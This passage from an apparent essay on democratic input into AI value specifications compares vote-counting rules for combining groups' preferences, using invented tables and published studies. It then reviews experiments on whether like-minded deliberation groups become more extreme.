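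Switzerland has already tried something similar, though its public came in only after the text was written. The developers of Apertus, an open language model, wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, drawing on traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. As *Apertus* (2025) reports, they then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check and gave an opinion, agreement ranged from 92.6% to 99.4%. (The paper gives an average of 97.3%, but its 11 figures average 96.4%.)

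The developers took this as evidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The evidence is weak, because the survey had no comparison group abroad, and people almost anywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should prevent harm and use verified facts. When respondents ranked the 11 articles by importance, they put knowledge and sound reasoning first and collective decision-making, arguably the most Swiss article, among the lowest. People who are shown a finished text also have little chance to raise needs it leaves out. The developers plan to open the charter to wider participation, which could help.

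Separate discussions in several countries are a better way to look for national differences. The Behavioural Insights Team reports on a forum about generative AI that Meta held in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants widely agreed that chatbots should cite sources and that users should know when they are talking to one. Brazilians and Spaniards felt strongly that people shouldn't have romantic relationships with chatbots, while Americans put more weight on legality. All four groups in STELA and both groups in CALMA had also asked for sources, so separate panels are more useful for questions such as chatbot romance than for confirming that people want sources.

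A national charter also needs something to interpret it. For training on controversial topics, the Apertus team had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score answers from 1 to 9 for how well they followed the charter. An AI judge may interpret a charter differently from the people the charter represents. In the Indian health study, Hamna and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 between the scores of two AI judges, but only about 0.13 between either judge and the human raters. Newer judges may do better, and rating health answers is a different task from applying a charter. Still, the Swiss team could have asked some of its survey respondents to score a sample of the same answers.

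Training a separate model for each constituency is getting cheaper, but most communities still can't afford it. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) adapted an open Qwen model for the information company Thomson Reuters. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million. They also report results for Snowdon, a version of the same Qwen model retrained to have different values. Snowdon scored 85.3% for political neutrality, compared with 51.5% for the original, but only 78.8% on adversarial safety tests, compared with 95.9%. A country that retrains another developer's model to follow its own constitution would therefore need to check that it hasn't made the model easier to misuse.

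National panels also don't solve the problem of small groups, because everyone in a country still shares one panel. About 143 people passed the attention check in the Swiss survey. If the sample had been representative, about 11 of them would have been Italian speakers, who make up roughly 8% of Switzerland's population.

The Danish proposal would protect minorities by printing their wording beside the majority's when a provision is contested. To have a group's wording printed, its supporters must show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, that it belongs to a constituency and not just to individuals, and that it is about values rather than facts. A central committee then decides whether they have shown this, so the minority still has to explain itself to other people.

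Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. When malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process withstood them until they exceeded 55% of the population. But the researchers assumed that all the developers were honest, and that honest committee members would recognise genuine disagreement 90% of the time. They didn't divide the citizens into separate constituencies, so the simulation can't show whether a committee would recognise a problem that only a small group experiences, which is the main reason to give that group its own panel.

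## Turning several groups' answers into one specification

A developer who consults several groups but trains only one model has to combine their answers. As in the urban and rural example, the counting rule can determine what goes into the specification even if nobody changes their mind.

### The same votes under four rules

In an invented example, panel members vote on three proposed rules for a chatbot, and the specification has room for only two. Group A makes up 80% of both the panel and the population, and Group B, a religious minority, makes up the other 20%. The satire rule lets the chatbot write jokes about any religion. The sources rule requires it to cite a source for factual claims. The holidays rule requires it to take minority religious holidays into account when it helps someone plan an event.

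| | 1. Satire rule | 2. Sources rule | 3. Holidays rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in group A | 85% | 75% | 60% |
| Agreement in group B | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Pooled vote | 74% | 75% | 67% |
| Average of the groups, equally weighted | 57.5% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Product of the groups' shares | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Lowest share (minimum) | 30% | 75% | 60% |

The pooled vote keeps the satire and sources rules. The average, the product and the minimum keep the sources and holidays rules. If there were room for only one rule, the pooled vote and the minimum would keep the sources rule, while the average and the product would keep the holidays rule.

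The holidays rule is included because the two groups have equal weight, not because of the multiplication. If the product instead weights the groups by population, the satire rule scores $0.85^{0.8}\times 0.30^{0.2}\approx 0.69$ and the holidays rule only 0.66, so the satire rule is included instead. The pooled vote would also switch to the holidays rule if group B made up more than about 28% of the population.

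The three equal-weight rules (average, product and minimum) also differ from one another. An average of 75% can mean 75% support in both groups, or 55% in one and 95% in the other. The product is higher when support is balanced (0.56 against 0.52 in this example). It also depends on proportional changes, so a rise from 30% to 33% in one group counts as much as a rise from 80% to 88% in the other. Under the minimum, the holidays rule would score 60% whether 61% or 95% of group B wanted it. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) tests the same three formulas against formal requirements. The average does not reward balance, and the minimum can stay the same when one party gains and nobody loses. The product meets both requirements as long as every value is above zero. The paper is about optimisation rather than AI values, but these properties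 of the formulas hold wherever they are used.

Mathematics alone can't determine which rule is fair. Under equal weights, one member of group B has as much influence as four members of group A. On a panel of 1,000, averaging this way selects a rule that 670 people accept over one that 740 accept. Whether that is better depends on how much the satire rule would hurt the people who reject it, which votes to agree or disagree don't measure.

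### When nobody chooses a rule

Developers who train on human ratings usually pool them without presenting this as a choice. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) lists two alternatives, both of which start with a separate model of each person's preferences. Developers can then have the models vote or combine them into one. The paper also argues that a rule used repeatedly should be judged over the whole series of decisions. A chatbot applies its specification in millions of conversations, so if group A's preference wins whenever the groups disagree, group B never gets its way. A proportional rule would favor group B in some of those cases.

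Other developers have a language model merge the answers, which leaves the choice of counting rule to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models the preferences of invented groups, in 600 cases where two counting rules pick different winners. In one experiment where the prompt didn't name a rule, the models picked the additive rule's winner in 55.6%, 26.9% and 60.9% of cases. Repeating an identical prompt changed the winner in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. When the prompt named the rule, all three models chose that rule's winner in all 1,500 trials. So a developer can safely let a model do this kind of counting if the prompt names the rule.

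Participants probably won't notice if the developer doesn't use an explicit rule to combine their answers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) cites a study in which people liked group statements from a simple prompt about as much as those from a more sophisticated method with an explicit rule. Explicit rules can also guide a model as it writes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that searches for wording that best suits the least satisfied participant. In a test with simulated participants, its statements suited that participant better than those from methods without this kind of search.

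### Who draws the groups

When groups have equal weight, the way people are divided into groups affects which statements pass. Suppose 90% of every group agrees with a statement. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates gives 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. Under the cut-off of about 0.723 in Collective Constitutional AI, the statement passes with two groups, only just passes with three and fails with four, even though the same people support it. If agreement is equal across groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each group to pass with two groups, 90% with three, 92% with four and 94% with five.

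Organisers can fix this by taking the $k$th root of the product when there are $k$ groups, which gives 0.90 each time. They could also drop the cut-off and keep the highest-scoring statements, but then splitting a group can change the ranking. Suppose the organisers divide group A into three regions with identical opinions and count each as a group. The equal-weight average becomes 71% for the satire rule and 69% for the holidays rule, so the satire rule is chosen. Under the product, the satire rule is also chosen if they divide group A into four. The minimum doesn't change when the parts of a group agree, but it can fall sharply when they don't. If only 25% of people in one region want the holidays rule, its score drops from 60% to 25% and the satire rule replaces it.

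Several people could exploit the way groups are defined. Leaders of a majority could ask the organisers to count its regions or denominations as separate groups. Opponents of a rule could search the data for a subgroup that dislikes it, and they will usually find one if the data covers enough traits. A developer who wants few outside constraints could combine a fixed approval cut-off with many groups, so that few rules pass and the developer's own text fills the gaps. An organiser who wants a particular rule could merge the people who object to it into a larger group.

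Voters can exploit the minimum too. With room for one statement, it selects the sources rule, at 75%, over the holidays rule, at 60%. If 16 in every 100 members of group B, about 3% of the whole panel, pretend to oppose the sources rule, its score falls to 59% and the holidays rule wins. Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards insincere votes, though some reward them less. In their example, a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Giving it 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6.

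Organisers can prevent much of this by publishing the groups, the counting rule and the cut-off before anyone votes. That is harder with opinion groups, which exist only after people have voted. The Polis software also builds on earlier clusterings when it forms groups. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from the final votes alone, using the software's limits. The number matched the published one in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct. But a statement with 87% agreement in every group scores 0.76 with two groups and 0.66 with three, so an arbitrary feature of the software could determine whether it passes.

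### Counting support across many splits

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) measured support across many divisions at once instead of relying on a single one. The researchers asked joint samples of US adults on Prolific what a chatbot should achieve when people bring it mental health questions. Participants chose objectives, such as a user in crisis avoiding impulsive actions, and seven mental health experts then wrote rules to achieve them. The researchers wanted to separate what people want from what they predict will work, because two people who both want a suicidal user to survive may disagree about which reply would help.

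In a first online dialogue, about 300 people submitted more than 1,000 statements. The researchers estimated each statement's support in every segment of the sample, by age, gender, religion, party, ethnicity, education, income, and opinion and use of AI, and scored it by its support in the least favourable segment. GPT-4 turned the statements scoring above about 50% into draft objectives, the experts revised them, and about 300 people voted on them in a second dialogue. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in its least favourable segment, thresholds the researchers call "somewhat arbitrary". All three statements in the invented example would fail this test, although the sources rule would fail by the smallest possible margin.

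The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support overall, and 92% to 96% in the least favourable segment. Requiring support across many segments can therefore still leave plenty to put in a specification. In an earlier process run by some of the same researchers, 76% of the public supported a full policy on mental health. The researchers suspect that people agree more easily on aims than on policies. That seems right, but it also means some of the disagreement may have moved to a stage the public didn't vote on. Few people would object to a user gaining "a better understanding of the issue", but more might object to the experts' rule against accepting a user's claims without checking them.

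Small samples also make the method less reliable. In the first dialogue, each statement received only about ten real votes, and a model predicted the rest. Hispanic participants made up 6% of the sample, so the average statement had fewer than one real vote from them. Everyone voted on every objective in the second dialogue, but with many small segments, at least one can still show low support by chance. Suppose 80% of people in each of 20 segments support an objective, and each segment has 30 people in the sample. If the segments were independent, the chance of measured support falling below the 66% threshold in at least one would be about 40%. This figure is rough because real segments overlap. Organisers who add more splits to protect more groups will also reject more statements by chance.

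An advantage of using the minimum across segments is that a segment's influence doesn't depend on its size. Only 19% of this sample was more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey, so an unweighted pooled vote would have given worried people far too little influence. With the minimum, they alone could still make an objective fail, though the worried people who sign up to Prolific may not be typical of other worried people.

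### Protecting minorities without naming them

Some rules don't need groups. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose using the proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Each member ranks the candidate statements. Members who make up a share $s$ of the panel can block a statement if they all prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than a share $1-s$ of the candidates. The core consists of the statements that no set of members can block. With 50 candidates, a fifth of the panel can block a statement if they all prefer the same 41 others to it. So if the members of group B all put the same nine statements at the bottom, they can block all nine.

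Nobody has to identify group B in advance, and dividing group A into regions doesn't give it extra power. At least one statement always survives, and members can find one by taking turns striking out their least favourite remaining statements, with an equal share of strikes each.

Chooi and colleagues suggest using the proportional veto core in tools such as the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for a group to agree on. The system currently uses the Schulze method, which lets even a slight majority override a minority. In tests on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the Schulze method and simple first-choice voting sometimes selected statements that a sizeable coalition could have blocked under the proportional veto core. The researchers didn't test the rule on a real panel, and ranking 50 statements is much more tiring than voting on them one at a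 time. Sampling statements and voters reduces the effort, but halving the permitted error takes about four times as many samples.

The result also depends on which statements are on the candidate list. If 1 in 100 candidate statements insults a group that makes up 5% of the panel, its members can block that statement, but if 30 in 100 do, they can't block them all. An organiser who can no longer manipulate the groups may therefore still be able to influence the result by choosing which statements go on the list.

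Chooi and colleagues look for a single statement, but a specification needs a list. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea so that any number of statements can pass. Members rank the statements and mark the ones they accept, and nobody can help block a statement they accept. The researchers object to a simple approval threshold because it can't distinguish scattered opponents from a united minority. In the invented panel, for example, about a quarter of members reject the satire rule and about a quarter reject the sources rule, but group B makes up more than half of the satire rule's opponents and only a fifth of the sources rule's. To balance minority protection against majority support, the version Dong and colleagues prefer also makes a minority's power to block depend on how many people approve of the statements it wants to block.

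### Meeting apart, then together

Organisers can also let groups talk separately first and then bring them together to decide. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran such a process with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024 and reported it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). The method grew out of work for OpenAI's grant programme, though this process was not about AI.

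The organisers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group because they might not fully identify with either the Israeli or the Palestinian side. About 100 people took part in the separate online dialogues, where each group listed its values, its hopes and the "red lines" it would not cross or accept others crossing. The organisers shared some of the results before the joint stage. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza named calls for forced displacement as a red line, and Israeli Jews said that they themselves would not talk about deporting Palestinians. When Israeli Jews named justifying the attack of October 7th as a red line, the facilitators worried that this would rule out discussing its causes. They agreed to distinguish justifying the attack from explaining it.

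About 120 people joined the final dialogue. They produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region, each with at least 84%. The groups differed in size, so the organisers used three scores that gave each group equal weight, but these produced different rankings. A call to recognise both sides' trauma came second of the five demands when the organisers repeatedly eliminated the demand with the fewest first-choice votes. It came last on minimum agreement and on a score that gave one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Agreement differed by only a few points, so the exact order matters less here than the differences between the rankings.

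This shows that a two-stage process can work under very difficult conditions, but not that meeting separately helped, because no comparison group met jointly from the start. The participants were also peacebuilders, who were already more willing than most people to look for agreement. The part most useful for a value specification is probably using the separate stage to find out what each group means by its words. The organisers also warn that looking for agreement across groups favours bland statements, a familiar problem in AI constitutions.

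They had also learned to be careful about using many splits. A statement might win support across the main divide but fail because a model predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would dislike it. So they also kept statements that did well under a second method, based on the one the social network X uses for Community Notes. This method estimates how much of a statement's support comes from general appeal and how much from its slant towards one side.

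Even if the groups meet separately first, a counting rule is still needed at the end. Group B will probably propose the holidays rule if it meets alone, but that proposal will still lose if the joint panel pools its votes and nobody changes their mind. Meeting separately gives group B control over what it proposes, and perhaps a better argument for it, but doesn't give it more votes.

The same is true of *Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building large citizens' assemblies out of smaller ones. People sign up for assemblies based on a locality, an issue or an identity, such as an ethnic group. These assemblies can federate by forming a parent assembly, with members chosen by lottery from the smaller ones. Parent assemblies can federate in the same way, so city assemblies could form a national assembly and eventually a global one.

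Each smaller assembly's expected number of seats is proportional to its population. Suppose three of them represent 80%, 15% and 5% of the people, and the parent assembly has ten seats. Their exact shares are 8, 1.5 and 0.5 seats. The lottery guarantees them 8, 1 and 0 seats, then gives the remaining seat to one of the two smaller assemblies with equal probability. Someone who belongs to three of the assemblies counts as a third of a person in each, and everyone has the same chance of a seat in the parent assembly.

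In a standard assembly, organisers choose which traits to balance, and Halpern and colleagues note that this is sometimes controversial and open to manipulation. Here people form the groups themselves. Splitting gains them almost nothing, because three groups that each have a third of the population together get about as many seats as one group with all of it. But because seats are proportional, group B would have about 20 in a parent assembly of 100, and the pooled vote would have the same result as before. Organisers who want to protect group B would still have to count votes by group.

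So far the proposal is mathematical. The researchers generated 6,400 random federations and found a lottery with the desired properties for all but 15, where the computation didn't finish. They haven't tried the method with people, and say it's unclear who would set up and pay for such a system. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to involve the public in international AI governance, is working towards a similar structure in practice. It wants both community assemblies and global citizen deliberation, and in September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies. If the assemblies' conclusions are to feed into a global conclusion, someone will have to decide how much weight each community gets.

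### Keeping several specifications

The developer could also keep the answers separate. In the invented example, group A could have a specification with the satire and sources rules, and group B one with the sources and holidays rules. On average, each group would then agree with its own specification at least as much as with either merged text.

| Specification | Average agreement in group A | Average agreement in group B |
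|---|---|---|
| Pooled vote (satire and sources rules) | 80% | 52.5% |
| Equal weights (sources and holidays rules) | 67.5% | 85% |
| A separate specification for each group | 80% | 85% |

Conitzer and colleagues compare using several specifications to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and go to two. They distinguish forming the groups beforehand, for example by country, from collecting everyone's answers and then grouping people who want similar things. Grouping by opinion should fit people better, because if the developer assigns specifications by religion, the 30% of group B who like the satire rule don't get it. Letting users choose their specification avoids that problem, and OpenAI has suggested similar future work on multiple defaults.

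The developer can use one model for several groups. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes "steerable" models, which adapt to a stated perspective, and contrasts them with models that present several reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model might respond to a group's name with a stereotype instead of what the group's members want, so the developer has to test it on each group. Overall figures can hide this error. In an example from the survey, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that reverses the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50%. Smaller groups are harder to test because they provide fewer answers to compare with the model's.

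Separate specifications don't help when one decision binds everyone. If a government uses an AI system to decide who qualifies for a benefit, applicants can't each choose the values it applies. Conitzer and colleagues say that for the US federal government, adopting two such systems would amount to splitting the country. Even a personal chatbot can affect people who didn't choose its specification. If a member of group A uses a chatbot to write jokes about group B's religion and posts them on a shared forum, group B's specification doesn't protect them. The developer could make some rules common to everyone and let others vary, but would need a counting rule for the common ones. The sources rule would be an easy choice for a common rule, because 75% of each group supports it. The satire rule would be much harder, because the dispute is partly about whether satire affects anyone besides the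 user.

Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, and that systems with different goals may conflict when they interact. Two people's AI agents might conflict, for example, if they negotiate a contract or plan an event under different rules. The researchers recommend avoiding competing AI systems where possible, or at least designing them to make conflict less likely.

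## Whether separate discussion makes opinions more extreme

Separate panels may change people's opinions as well as record them. If everyone in a discussion group begins on the same side of a question, talking may push them further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. If one panel began mildly in favour of a rule and another began mildly against it, both could finish with strong views on their original sides, which would make it harder for the organisers to write one specification for both.

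The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from experiments on immigration and other public policies. None of the experiments had like-minded groups choose values for an AI system.

### How talking could push a group further

One explanation is that like-minded people mostly hear arguments for their own side. Suppose there are six good arguments for a rule and six against it. Eight people who favour the rule each know three arguments for it and one against it, picked at random, so 75% of the arguments each person knows support the rule. If they share only the supporting arguments, each person ends up knowing about six for the rule and still only one against, which raises the supporting share to 86%. Anyone whose opinion follows the balance of arguments they know will then support the rule more strongly.

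Together, the same eight people know, on average, 4.6 of the six opposing arguments. If they mention everything they know, the supporting share falls to about 56%. This kind of polarisation therefore depends on members not mentioning the other side's arguments, and a moderator who asks for objections might reverse it.

Members also compare themselves with one another. *Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018), a study of conversations about the Swedish language in Finland, explains that groups tend to appreciate extreme versions of the majority's opinion. A member who wants approval may therefore take a stronger position. If several members do this, the group's average opinion becomes more extreme, and anyone who wants to stay ahead of it has to take an even stronger position.

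Conformity can shift the average too, even if nobody goes beyond the majority's position. Say four members rate their support for a rule at 8 out of 10 and a fifth rates it at 3. If the fifth gives in and changes to 8, the average rises from 7 to 8. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) calls this kind of convergence homogenisation and distinguishes it from polarisation. Both can happen in a group at once, and an organiser who looks only at averages can't tell them apart.

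These explanations lead to different predictions. People who only wanted approval should give milder answers in private, whereas people persuaded by new arguments should keep their new opinions.

### Liberal and conservative groups in Colorado

Schkade and colleagues had 63 people from Boulder and Colorado Springs discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and those from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative, so the two cities' participants were further apart than before the discussions. Members of the same group also agreed more with one another afterwards.

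Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme, so people weren't just exaggerating in front of the others. Conformity could still have played a part, since someone who has just defended a position aloud may stick to it on a private form.

The experiment had no mixed groups, so it can't show what the same people would have done in them. It also had no moderators, discussion rules or briefing materials, and organisers of AI panels often provide at least some of these. Each of STELA's focus groups, for example, had a moderator. The Colorado result is therefore a better guide to what happens when like-minded people talk without this support than to what happens on a well-run separate panel.

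### Opponents and supporters of immigration in Finland

*Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) compared like-minded and mixed groups directly. The researchers surveyed adults in the Turku region and combined their answers to 14 questions about immigration into a scale from 0 (against) to 14 (in favour). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the remaining volunteers to like-minded groups, mixed groups or a control group that only filled in surveys.

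In spring 2012, 207 people came to discuss immigration, 86 of them opponents and 121 supporters. Five like-minded groups had only opponents, ten had only supporters, and eleven mixed groups each had four people from each side. Everyone heard the same short factual briefing. Trained moderators then read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving reasons, and the groups talked for about four hours, including lunch. Nobody told participants whether their group was like-minded or mixed.

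| | Before | After | Change | Change beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents in like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Opponents in mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| Opponents in the control group | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 | |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |
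| Supporters in the control group | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 | |

Opponents became more tolerant even when they talked only to other opponents, the reverse of what happened in Colorado Springs. But opponents in the control group moved almost as far without discussing anything. One likely reason is regression to the mean. People picked for their strong answers usually give slightly milder ones the next time, because some of them had answered more strongly than they normally would. So talking to each other doesn't seem to have made opponents more extreme, but it may not have made them much more tolerant either.

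The supporters look more like the Colorado groups. They became only 0.29 points more favourable after like-minded discussion, but supporters in the control group became half a point less favourable, a difference of about 0.8 points. This comparison is rough, partly because the opponents in the control group started further from the middle than those who joined the discussions, and so had more room to drift back.

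The distance between the two sides followed a similar pattern, shrinking by 33% among people in mixed groups, 17% in the control group and only 7% in the like-minded groups. Separate discussion seems to have left the two sides further apart than no discussion would have, though no further apart than they were at the start.

The change among opponents lasted. Three weeks later, those from the like-minded groups had moved up again, to 6.15, close to the 6.32 of those from mixed groups. By then 16 of the 42 had crossed the midpoint of the scale, up from 10 on the day. In the mixed groups, 18 of 44 had crossed it, and no supporter crossed in the other direction. The control group didn't fill in this last survey, so some of the later movement may again have been unrelated to the discussions.

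Opponents were also harder to recruit, and those who came were milder, averaging 4.68 on the first survey compared with 4.33 for all the opponents invited. Five groups of fairly mild opponents are weak evidence of how people with strong views behave among themselves.

### Knowledge, empathy and voice in the same experiment

The like-minded Finnish groups didn't reinforce their members' factual mistakes, which is another possible risk of separate discussion. On ten questions about immigration, correct answers rose by 19 percentage points in the like-minded groups and by 22 in the mixed ones. People learned the facts covered in the briefing, so the briefing probably caused most of the improvement.

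*Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2017) measured participants' willingness to consider immigrants' perspectives on a scale from 0 to 1. Opponents of immigration went from 0.42 to 0.46 in like-minded groups and from 0.39 to 0.47 in mixed groups. Only the rise in mixed groups was statistically significant, and the difference between the two rises was not. Supporters went from 0.67 to 0.71 in like-minded groups and from 0.63 to 0.60 in mixed groups, and the difference between these changes was significant. The control group didn't change. When the researchers let participants donate €5 of their €90 payment to the Red Cross, half of the supporters and 28% of the opponents did so.

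These figures measure empathy with immigrants, whom the policy affects, not with people on the other side of the debate. The equivalent on an AI panel would be members who like religious satire starting to consider how it affects believers. The Finnish results suggest that separate discussion needn't make them less willing to do so.

Having affected people present may help more. Opponents who had an immigrant in their discussion group moved about 0.8 points further towards tolerance than other opponents, though only 28 opponents were in such groups. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that having few immigrants in a group was associated with polarisation against immigration. It found little sign that group pressure mattered, which counts against conformity as the main explanation here. People who became more extreme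 had similar backgrounds to those who became more moderate, and both learned during the day.

One hope for separate panels is that quieter people will speak more. In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017) expected discussion to be more equal in like-minded groups, and expected people with fewer resources to leave them feeling more politically effective. People with more resources still tended to be more active in both like-minded and mixed groups. They did find that people with fewer resources felt more equal in like-minded groups. Feeling equal may make people more willing to come back, but it doesn't get their concerns on the list if others still do most of the talking.

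### More recent experiments

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a chatbot could prepare people for a discussion. They recruited 1,173 Americans on Prolific and put them in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a short neutral text about one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasters, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Some people then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning, others wrote down their thoughts, and the controls watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes, without a moderator.

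The researchers measured extremity as the distance, from 0 to 3, from the neutral point of a seven-point scale. During the discussion, extremity rose by 0.32 in the 88 one-sided groups, from 2.08 to 2.39. It rose by 0.04 in the 303 two-sided groups, which could easily be chance. A rise of 0.32 is about what you'd get if one member of every trio moved one step further from neutral and the other two didn't move.

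Li and colleagues tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, but for some policies they couldn't recruit enough people on one side. Their one-sided groups therefore resulted from recruitment shortages, whereas in Finland people were assigned to such groups by lot. About 53% of the groups on broadcasting were one-sided, compared with 17% on facial recognition and none on Medicaid, so one-sided groups differed from the others in topic as well as membership. After adjusting for topic, earlier opinions and demographics, Li and colleagues still found a gap of 0.23. This makes a real effect plausible, but the adjustment can't account for unmeasured differences.

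People can also become more extreme by themselves. Before any discussion, those who had written down their thoughts held positions 0.13 points more extreme than those who had watched the video, though this difference disappeared by the end of the experiment. Asking raters to explain their choices in writing might therefore strengthen their opinions a little, even if they never meet.

In the allocation experiment in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation over three rounds. The researchers varied whether groups were like-minded or mixed, and whether they had to decide unanimously or take the median of members' proposals. Discussion made the allocations more moderate in both kinds of group and under both rules. Selfish people in mixed groups gave up the most, and generous people kept slightly more than before.

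However, the effect vanished once people decided alone again. This fits the idea that people follow a norm while others are watching, though it differs from the Colorado result, where anonymous opinions had changed too. If panel members agree on a rule at the end of a discussion, the specification may therefore preserve a compromise that they would abandon a week later. Organisers could hold a second, private vote to check whether members still want the rule.

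Discussion in mixed groups often brings people's opinions closer together, but not on every question. In 2019, the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues ran America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll. This format gives a representative sample balanced materials and access to experts, and surveys people before and after. More than 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend in moderated mixed groups, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the policies that had divided them most.

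Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two similar online events held with Meta. The one closest to a value specification was the 2023 forum on generative AI, which had 1,529 participants and a control group of 1,094. After discussion, opinions were less spread out on 40 of 44 questions and more spread out on the other four. At an earlier forum on online safety and virtual worlds, however, opinions became more spread out on 28 of 71 questions, compared with only two in its control group.

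Goyal and colleagues also measured opinion mixing, meaning how much people change places relative to one another. The average can change without any mixing, as when everyone moves one point towards a stricter rule. There can also be a lot of mixing with no change in the average, as when some sceptics and supporters switch sides. They measured mixing with Kendall's rank correlation, which can be converted into the share of pairs of people who keep the same order. On a typical question in the generative AI forum, about 66% of pairs kept their order after discussion, compared with 69% in the control group. The difference is modest but appeared on 41 of the 44 questions.

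If everyone in a group became more extreme together, the group would show little mixing, so the measure could help distinguish people reconsidering a question from people encouraging one another to be more extreme. Goyal and colleagues didn't apply it to like-minded groups. The Finnish data could be suitable for trying this, because supporters and opponents there discussed the same topic in both kinds of group.

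### Why the results differ

Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, about half of which found that deliberation increased polarisation and about half that it reduced it. The experiments described here differ in their moderators, information, topics and measures, and each difference could explain part of the disagreement.

The best evidence concerns moderators and rules, because researchers have varied them while holding the topic constant. In 2014 Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues sorted 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups according to their opinions on the status of Swedish in Finland. Half the groups had discussion rules and a moderator, and the other half talked freely. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the free discussions but not in the moderated ones. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports the same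 contrast for groups that met in person or online. The two papers probably share some data, so they don't count as independent confirmations.

This also fits the results from Colorado and from Li and colleagues' groups, where nobody moderated and opinions became more extreme. But moderation can't be a complete safeguard, given how the supporters of immigration moved relative to their control group. The experiment on Swedish also tested rules and moderators together, so it can't show whether rules alone are enough. That matters to organisers with small budgets, since rules cost nothing and moderators are expensive.

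Software might do some of a moderator's work. The platform used for Meta's forums gives each speaker up to 45 seconds and keeps a queue, but the groups were mixed, so the results don't show whether these rules would restrain a like-minded group. Li and colleagues' chatbot instead prepared people in advance. Extremity in one-sided groups rose by 0.24 among people who had talked to the chatbot and by 0.36 among those who had watched the video, a difference that could be due to chance.

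The evidence that balanced information prevents polarisation is weaker. Sunstein credits it with keeping the groups in Fishkin's Deliberative Polls from polarising systematically. But Li and colleagues gave everyone a neutral text, and their one-sided groups still became more extreme. In the Finnish immigration experiment, how much people learned didn't predict how their opinions changed. The kind of information may matter, though. The Finnish briefing left out contested subjects such as crime and unemployment, whereas Deliberative Polls give participants arguments for and against each proposal. In the example with eight people, a neutral list of facts would leave the group's arguments as one-sided as before, while a list of the six opposing arguments would balance them.

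New arguments may be less important than the example implies, however. Goyal and colleagues had a language model code 6,232 statements from a 2021 event with American colleges and universities. Groups moved further towards a proposal when members spoke in its favour, and even people who had said nothing about it moved. This link was stronger when speakers gave examples and anecdotes to support their points, but not when their points were new. The analysis can't establish causes, since people might speak in favour of a proposal because they had already begun to support it. Still, it suggests that a moderator should ask members for reasons, not just new ideas.

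The topic probably affects which way a group moves. Every significant change in the Finnish immigration experiment was towards tolerance, among supporters and opponents alike. Some arguments against immigration may be hard to make aloud in front of a moderator, even to people who agree with them. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) found a similar shift in more than 500 mock juries, which awarded more money than their median member had wanted beforehand. The researchers' explanation was that arguments for higher awards have a built-in advantage.

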